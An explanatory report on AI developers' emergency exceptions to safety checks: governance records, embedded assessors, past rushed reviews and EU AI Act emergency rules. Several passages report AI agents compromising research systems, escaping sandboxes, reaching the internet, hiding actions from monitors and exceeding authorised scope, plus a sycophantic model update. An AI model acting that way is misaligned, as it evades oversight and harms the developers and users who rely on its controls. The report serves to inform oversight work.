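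Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. An engineer who asked about the loan in Case B could have found out that there was no recommendation. Any employee can also report a suspected violation, which OpenAI promises to investigate and, if the report is correct, to remedy. But a decision made without the group isn't in itself a violation, and OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to publish the results of these investigations.

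Outsiders would be most likely to notice a rushed public release. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each area of danger and the reasons for its decision. It also publishes information about safeguards for models above the High threshold. A much shorter list of tests than usual would stand out. But OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures, and lending a model to one group of defenders for two weeks might not count as a major deployment.

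The Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events, such as a serious incident, have materially undermined that justification. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary at that point if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so a temporary change to an old model could go unreported.

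OpenAI must publish material changes to that framework, with its justifications, in a change log within 30 days. It also assesses the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice, it must draw up and carry out a plan to fix this. The 30-day deadline applies to changes in the rules themselves, so outsiders are more likely to learn that OpenAI has permanently relaxed a requirement than that it briefly ignored one.

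Anthropic comes closer to a public record of exceptions by promising to report noteworthy deviations from its stated safeguards. But its Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so a deviation that began just after one report might go unpublished for half a year. Anthropic also decides which deviations are noteworthy.

| Record | What it covers | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group records | Reports to the group, its decision and its reasoning | OpenAI; employees may request a summary | No deadline |
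| OpenAI, published test results | Tests, reasons for release and, above High, safeguards | The public, possibly with redactions | For major deployments |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework change log | Material changes to the rules | The public | Within 30 days |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Noteworthy deviations from stated safeguards | The public | Generally in a later report; reports appear every three to six months |

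Weak governance provisions were common across the industry in 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which concerns how a company organises and oversees its decisions about risk. A company that combined the best practices already in its peers' frameworks would have scored 75%. The study found gaps such as missing change logs.

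The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company with careful but unwritten habits would score badly. Written rules are still worth measuring for emergency exceptions, because a tired manager at midnight may not know or follow an unwritten habit. The gap between 20% and 75% suggests that most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

### Four outside assessors at OpenAI

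On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessor works temporarily inside a company and studies its internal systems, whereas most earlier evaluators tested models from outside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors' access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models from different points in training, and conversations with the staff responsible. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

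Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward such behaviour, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

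Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI find and correct faults during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks this arrangement resembles contract work.

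This work might reveal an emergency exception. METR could find, for example, that staff had continued the training run despite a serious warning. But thezvi points out that none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An investigation of an exception would need to check this. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it would cover how test results influence release decisions.

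### What the assessors can hear and publish

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wanted to tell Apollo that a manager had used an uncleared model the previous weekend. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may speak with. If the engineer were not on it, Apollo's assessors would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who feared the manager might well decide not to report it.

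If the conversation did take place, Apollo could publish what it had heard only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently, as thezvi reports. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers would know that something was missing, but they might not learn that it concerned an uncleared model.

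There are good reasons for some of these restrictions. Employees can be mistaken, and a published rumour about a security weakness might help an attacker. OpenAI told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as part of seven principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a software flaw that attackers could exploit. But when a company decides to skip a review, there may be nothing to fix, and a delay would mainly postpone public questions about the decision.

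### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

After Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give them employee-like access at OpenAI too.

Critics argue that the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the NPR report that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the research teams. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a personal stake in the dispute, but he also knows the subject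 well because he was the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the tools, but employees can normally also read internal messages and speak freely with colleagues. OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge in the ordinary sense of its words. thezvi reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the programme as a first step with capable partners.

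For emergency exceptions, access to Slack may matter more than some of the technical access, because a rushed decision is likely to appear first in messages and only later, if at all, in formal documents. But even full employee-like access would only help assessors discover the decision. It wouldn't let them veto a launch, since most employees can't do that either.

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can do after the event. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged considerably less reliable than human researchers. They still published their findings in August, the month after the attack. A smaller event with a clear decision log would take much less reading.

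### Anthropic's evaluator is also a business partner

Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. As described, this arrangement is closer to the September promises than OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors.

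Accenture's independence is questionable. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Even honest Accenture staff who discovered an unapproved release on a Sunday would have to decide how forcefully to object to a client and partner whose future business their colleagues depend on.

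Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work. Anthropic would then not pay the evaluators, but they would still depend on it for access.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

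An auditor of this kind could check whether a company has a procedure for emergency exceptions and whether staff follow it. In a sample of twenty urgent decisions, for example, the auditor might find that six had no recorded reason. But an audit of controls normally covers a past period, and none of the reported commitments requires a company to get the auditor's approval before a release. Tom's Guide notes that the companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders may see and which risks they investigate.

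The published accounts of the accord and of the two companies' assessment programmes describe no right for outsiders to block an urgent release, and no duty to tell them when one is happening. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover oversight and dispute resolution, but a way to settle disputes about an assessment would not by itself give an assessor power over a launch.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear escalation mechanisms. In Case B, a quarterly report would come too late to affect the loan. An assessor who was always present might notice the loan on the first night, but would then need to know whom to call and whether that person could cut off access before morning.

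## What happened when AI safety checks were rushed, skipped or tightened in a hurry?

In the known cases where an AI developer rushed a safety check or acted without one, no public account reports anyone claiming that waiting would have been dangerous. In two of these cases, employees or journalists blamed a launch date or competition. In the others, the motive is unknown or had little to do with a deadline. When developers have acted urgently for safety, they did so to stop or limit a model.

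### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. The test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public the following March. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that the test had used the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

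OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance. According to The Optimist, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Sam Altman, an employee told one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting at which the executives had not mentioned it. Kokotajlo also said that after the safety board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the new Bing more widely. Microsoft said that the wider release in early 2023 had gone through a safety review.

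This looks like a plain breach, since nobody has pointed to a waiver. Nobody claimed an emergency either. Microsoft was preparing to challenge Google in search, but that doesn't show that a deadline caused the team to skip the review. The team may have thought of a small trial as preparation for a release that would be reviewed later. But the people in India were members of the public, and a review could protect them only if it came before the trial.

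### Did lawyers clear GPT-4 Turbo?

The same board was involved in a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time of the launch, gave sworn testimony about it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

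Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to Hagey, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

Whether the episode involved a waiver, a breach or neither depends on facts that are still in dispute. If the lawyers concluded that the board's rules didn't cover GPT-4 Turbo, there was no exception, because no requirement applied. If they lifted a requirement that did apply, they granted a waiver, and it would matter whether they had the authority to do that. If they did neither, releasing the model without the board's approval would have been a breach. Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her, and it doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo reached customers without approval.

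Murati now runs a rival company, so she may have an interest in the dispute. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), so simple hostility doesn't explain her account well. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

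The trial also produced evidence about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because the company had released it without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The reported testimony suggests that directors could learn about a major release too late to ask questions, but not that OpenAI needed their consent.

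No one in either case said that the model had to be released because delay was dangerous. The alleged justification for GPT-4 Turbo was that the lawyers had already dealt with the requirement. If an executive can decide that a rule doesn't apply to a model, they don't need an emergency clause to bypass it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. The company had already published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which required the model to be tested for dangerous abilities before release. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests into one week to meet the launch date. According to Futurism's summary of the report, members of the safety team described pressure to hurry. One employee said that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was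 safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process".

OpenAI denied that it had cut corners, though its spokesperson Lindsey Held agreed that the launch had been stressful for employees. The company had lined up human evaluators in several cities for the tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Ayag, who covered the dispute for the news site Rappler. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said practice runs had left enough time to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been squeezed and said the team had decided afterwards not to do it again.

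By OpenAI's account, the review was expedited but approval still came before release. The critics' account is more serious, because a company that has already fixed its launch date may also treat the test results as decided. Planning a party in advance doesn't prove that this happened, since the party could have been cancelled. It would be more useful to know whether anyone with the power to postpone the launch was willing to do so, but the press accounts don't settle this.

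Neither side mentioned a public danger that made the May date urgent. Among the older cases, this is the clearest example of a commercial deadline shortening a safety review, and even the defender of the tests agreed that time was short.

### From six months to a few days

By April 2025 OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Evaluators had been given six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the shorter schedule reckless, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. City AM attributed the change to the race with Google, Meta and xAI.

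The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, argued that automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance". He has a point, because the number of days is a poor measure of the amount of testing. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which would take people weeks. But automation helps least with the slow parts of a review, such as a laboratory study or an expert's search for dangers that nobody had listed.

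OpenAI had changed its practice for every model, which is closer to changing the rule than to expediting one review.

A few months later, in July 2025, OpenAI instead delayed a release for more safety testing. Altman postponed the company's first open model in years, whose weights anyone would be able to download, for the second time that summer and gave no new date. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek account of the decision, reports that he said OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas again, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open model on the day of the announcement, so the delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage to a competitor. Safety may not have been the only reason, since the vice president in charge of the model said the team wanted to be proud of it in every respect.

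### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. It praised poor ideas and could encourage users' anger or impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, published in early May, the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because the test results and users' reactions were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision.

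The people entitled to approve OpenAI's update approved it, so the release was not an exception, but they gave the testers' doubts too little weight. OpenAI did not mention a deadline in its explanation. The company had a commercial motive, which was to please its users, but that did not require it to hurry.

The withdrawal was an emergency restriction. Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Sunday change resembles the overnight filter in Case A, but OpenAI's choice was easier because it could return to an older version it knew well.

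The update is better documented publicly than any of the earlier cases. OpenAI published the sequence of events, admitted that testers had raised doubts, and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the measurements look good. Millions of people had already seen the fault, so it would have been difficult for OpenAI to stay silent.

### The prompt change at xAI

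At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and broke internal policies, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompts.

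The change clearly breached an approval requirement. The approval was an ordinary check by colleagues rather than a sign-off under a safety framework, but it covered what a public chatbot told its users. xAI did not name the person who made the change or explain the motive. The change concerned a political subject, and there is no sign that anyone faced a sales deadline or claimed an emergency.

xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and track code, so that the public could examine every change. It also promised extra checks to prevent staff from altering a prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The published prompts amount to a partial decision log. Readers can see what changed and when, but the text of a prompt does not reveal who approved it or why. They also have to trust that the published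 version is the one that Grok uses.

### OpenAI stops work in the summer of 2026

The largest emergency restrictions so far followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems, and on 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

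Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, which protect public users, as part of its testing procedure. Nobody had made an emergency exception to start the tests that went wrong. Testers have a sound reason to switch off these safeguards, because they may underestimate what a model can do if they leave its refusals on. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards would have prevented the incident. This routine, authorised relaxation of safeguards therefore did more damage than any of the irregular decisions described above.

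A second set of restrictions applied to OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI did not need the government's consent, but a White House official told reporters that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

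OpenAI has described the reason for the two-week training pause in different ways. On 18 August it told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused some training to harden its infrastructure. The statements are compatible if the incident was one reason among several.

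Whether a restriction counts as an emergency measure depends on the reason for it. Shutting down the container service was an emergency restriction because OpenAI acted during a crisis to contain a danger. Slowing down Astra was closer to following the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models, although OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it only suspected that the model was Critical. If it had waited for proof, the work would have continued for three more weeks, until the 1 September announcement.

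### Permission to start again

OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each workload (a separate training or research job) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. Amelia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

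This procedure was the reverse of an emergency exception, because each job stayed stopped until someone cleared it. It probably put pressure on whoever cleared the jobs, because many teams were waiting. OpenAI's August post does not name the people who gave permission or list the jobs they refused, so an outsider cannot tell whether popular projects were approved more easily than obscure ones.

Safety and alignment research got priority access to the new, more secure systems. Unlike the 2023 exemption for "safety-enhancing development", this did not lower the standard for safety work. That seems better, because a dangerous model can escape containment during a safety experiment as well as a commercial one, and researchers would have an incentive to describe ordinary training as safety work if the label exempted them from the rules.

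On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back, and on 3 September it released Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced. The release did not depend on the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was several weeks late because everything had stopped after the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic did not follow at first. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, Axios had observed that both companies were slowing some work without stopping.

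### The second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent practising a search task found a gap in the training system's network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's reports.

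If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applied here, the teams breached the new procedure by about two hours in its second month. The rule covers likely violations of a critical security boundary, so it may not have applied if staff first gave the alert a lower priority. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would save little time in a similar case, because most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started looking.

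OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would notice only afterwards.

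The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that had investigated the July attack, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The published case for restarting therefore relied mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

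According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee may propose that the company publish an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, which only advises on releases, makes the final decision. But the policy deals with failures of safeguards and misbehaving models, so it may not cover a manager's decision to let a job resume too early.

### The release that did not happen

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and cited the decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

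OpenAI refused to move the model to the next stage while it was still unreleased. An ordinary sign-off should allow that, so this was neither an exception nor an emergency restriction. It is also the strongest evidence in these cases that companies don't always put the launch date first, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of its most advanced product while its rivals were bringing out new models. OpenAI hasn't published who made the decision or what the model would have to do to pass, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a later release meets the standard that this one failed.

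### Strong cyber models for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given defenders early access to models that are unusually good at cyberattack, which is the kind of access the water companies ask for in Case B. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, but offered it to a limited group of organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic's scaling policy had not required this restriction, according to the model's system card, the testing report that accompanies it.

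Anthropic therefore did not present the early access as a way around its safety rules. It assessed the model, published the results and then released it more narrowly than its policy required. The reason to hurry was real but general, since attackers would have similar models before long and each month of preparation would help. Nobody had to decide overnight, during an attack, whether to share a model whose review was unfinished.

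OpenAI took a similar route with Astra. It concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the Preparedness Framework, but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune reported that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue after watching how the testers used the model.

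Testers received access to these functions after the ordinary approval, so this was a staged release rather than an emergency exception. Keeping the testers' names secret is understandable, since attackers could use a list to choose whose accounts to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that every tester is a defender with a good reason to be there. The public version was more restrictive than OpenAI ultimately wanted, and the company warned that its checks might stop legitimate defensive work. A water company outside the chosen group could still have been in the position of Case B.

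### Did deadlines do more than emergencies?

One explanation for these cases is that commercial deadlines cause more departures from safety checks than declared emergencies do. The table sorts the cases by the best available classification.

| Case | Classification | Emergency claimed? | Evidence of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Probably a plain breach | No | Motive unknown |
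| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed: outside the rule, a waiver or a breach | No | Motive unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Expedited review | No | Staff blamed the launch date |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Change of practice | No | Press blamed competition; OpenAI credited automation |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Ordinary approval, then emergency restriction | Only for the withdrawal | Favourable user reactions, but no known deadline |
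| Grok's prompt, 2025 | Plain breach | No | None |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Emergency restriction and ordinary rule | Yes, for stopping | Company accepted delay and cost |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Approval withheld | No | Company gave up a planned release |
| Early access for defenders, 2026 | Staged release | No, though defenders needed a head start | Not established |

In the first six cases, a developer or its staff hurried, skipped or misjudged a check. There is direct evidence of commercial pressure in two of them, though OpenAI disputes the criticism in both. A declared emergency explains none of the six. This is the direction the hypothesis predicts, but two cases against none is weak support. The other four can't be attributed to deadlines just because the developers are businesses. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, is quoted by ITPro as blaming a culture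 that puts growth ahead of safety, but that is still an allegation.

The number of cases is also too small to show that emergency exceptions are rare. Suppose that the six were a random sample of all such departures. If emergencies explained 39% of departures, the chance of finding none in six would be:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

So even a perfect sample of this size could not rule out, at the usual 95% level, that more than a third of departures were emergencies. This sample is far from perfect, since most of the cases come from one company and they became known through leaks, a trial or failures that users could see. Employees who think management sacrificed safety for a launch date have a reason to talk to a newspaper, but colleagues who helped lend a model to a hospital during a crisis may see no need to, and the company has no general duty to tell anyone.

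Pauses were documented more openly than rushed or skipped checks. OpenAI published dates and reasons for its pauses within weeks. Outsiders learned about the missing approval in India from a former employee, more than a year later. They learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o from anonymous staff. Murati's sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute came more than two years after the model's launch. Companies have more reason to publicize a pause, which can make them look responsible, than to record a skipped check.

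An emergency clause would not have helped in any of the six cases, because nobody could honestly have invoked it. In India and in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, the trouble began with the question of whether the model needed approval at all.

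## What do AI laws and government rules allow in an emergency?

In an emergency, the European Union's AI Act allows a national authority to let someone use a high-risk AI system before the ordinary checks are complete, and police and rescue services may start before the authority has answered. The exception covers systems for particular sensitive uses, such as recruitment or policing, but not general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing such a model, so there is no approval for an emergency clause to suspend. Developers must instead assess their models, publish information and report serious incidents. In California, a large developer can also be fined for departing from its own safety framework.

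### Using a high-risk system before its assessment is complete

The AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including marking exams, selecting job applicants and keeping water and electricity supplies operating safely. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

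Article 46 of the Act allows an exception if a reasoned request is made to the market surveillance authority, the national agency that polices products already on sale. The authority may grant the request only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets, so a provider's financial loss from waiting is not sufficient grounds.

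The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, so the exception lets the provider finish the procedure later but does not waive the requirements themselves. This condition is demanding because officials may have to decide within hours whether the system complies, before the provider has finished demonstrating that it does. An honest authority with little evidence would have to refuse, however serious the emergency.

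Permission applies only in the authority's own country and only for a limited period, during which the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The Act sets no maximum length for that period and no deadline for the authority to answer a request.

The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, who have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, the permission stands. If a government objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the permission was justified. If it was not, the authority must withdraw it. Article 46 combines prior consent from one outside body with later review by others, but a one-week permission could expire before the deadline for objections.

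Police and civil protection authorities may use an AI system before getting permission if the urgency is justified, either by exceptional reasons of public security or by a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or afterwards, without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

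The duty to discard results can't undo an evacuation that a fire service has already carried out based on the system's output. But it stops an agency from keeping the longer-term benefits of an unjustified use, such as a list of suspects. Private developers have no comparable right to act before getting approval.

For some systems, it is unclear which authority would receive the request. In July 2026 the EU gave its AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced AI, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment grants the office the powers that national authorities have under one section of the Act, but Article 46 is in another chapter. The explanatory notes suggest that the office should have all of a national authority's powers, although permission under Article 46 applies within one member state. It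 would be better to settle this before an urgent request arrives.

### The 24-hour rule for live face recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act generally forbids police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, for example by running face recognition on live street cameras. A member state may allow it for narrow purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

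Under Article 5(3), police may begin an urgent search without authorisation if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The fixed limit makes this rule easier to enforce than Article 46, because a request made after 30 hours is plainly late. But the limit doesn't cover the decision, so if a judge takes three days to answer, the Act does not clearly require the police to stop in the meantime.

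The outside body also checks different things under the two exceptions. A court checks whether a particular face recognition search is necessary and proportionate, while a market surveillance authority checks whether a system meets technical requirements. Even in an emergency, the police must have assessed how their face recognition system affects fundamental rights before they use it, so much of the slow work is done before the emergency begins. Urgency lets them postpone only the authorisation and the system's entry in an EU database.

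Under a related rule, police who use a high-risk system to search recorded images for a suspect must generally obtain authorisation beforehand or request it within 48 hours.

### When do these rules start?

The rule on live face recognition has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. For many of those products, such as medical devices, only the emergency exceptions in the product's own law will apply.

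The regulation left Article 46 unchanged and did not postpone the section that contains it, so the exception has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it has almost no effect until December 2027, because the requirements it offers temporary relief from do not yet bind anyone. National authorities have about a year to decide who will answer urgent requests.

### Cases A and B in Europe

In Case A, the developer wants to install a hurried filter in a chat model that hospitals rely on. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because a hospital uses it, but a system intended to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition: a change that the original assessment did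 not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

A filter that blocks only a newly discovered trick might not qualify. A filter that also blocks legitimate questions from doctors could make the system less accurate, and its provider might then need Article 46. The provider can always disable the system without permission. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must also correct, withdraw or disable a system immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the law.

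Case B would probably fall outside Article 46. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the water supply, but the Act's explanatory notes exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that only searches a water company's software for a flaw would therefore need no conformity assessment. It might need one if it also controlled the pumps.

The Act might not apply if a state's security services took over the defence. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The exclusion requires no emergency, request or record under the Act, so a government that needs to act quickly may find it more convenient than Article 46. However, a water company repairing its own network could hardly claim that its purpose was exclusively national security.

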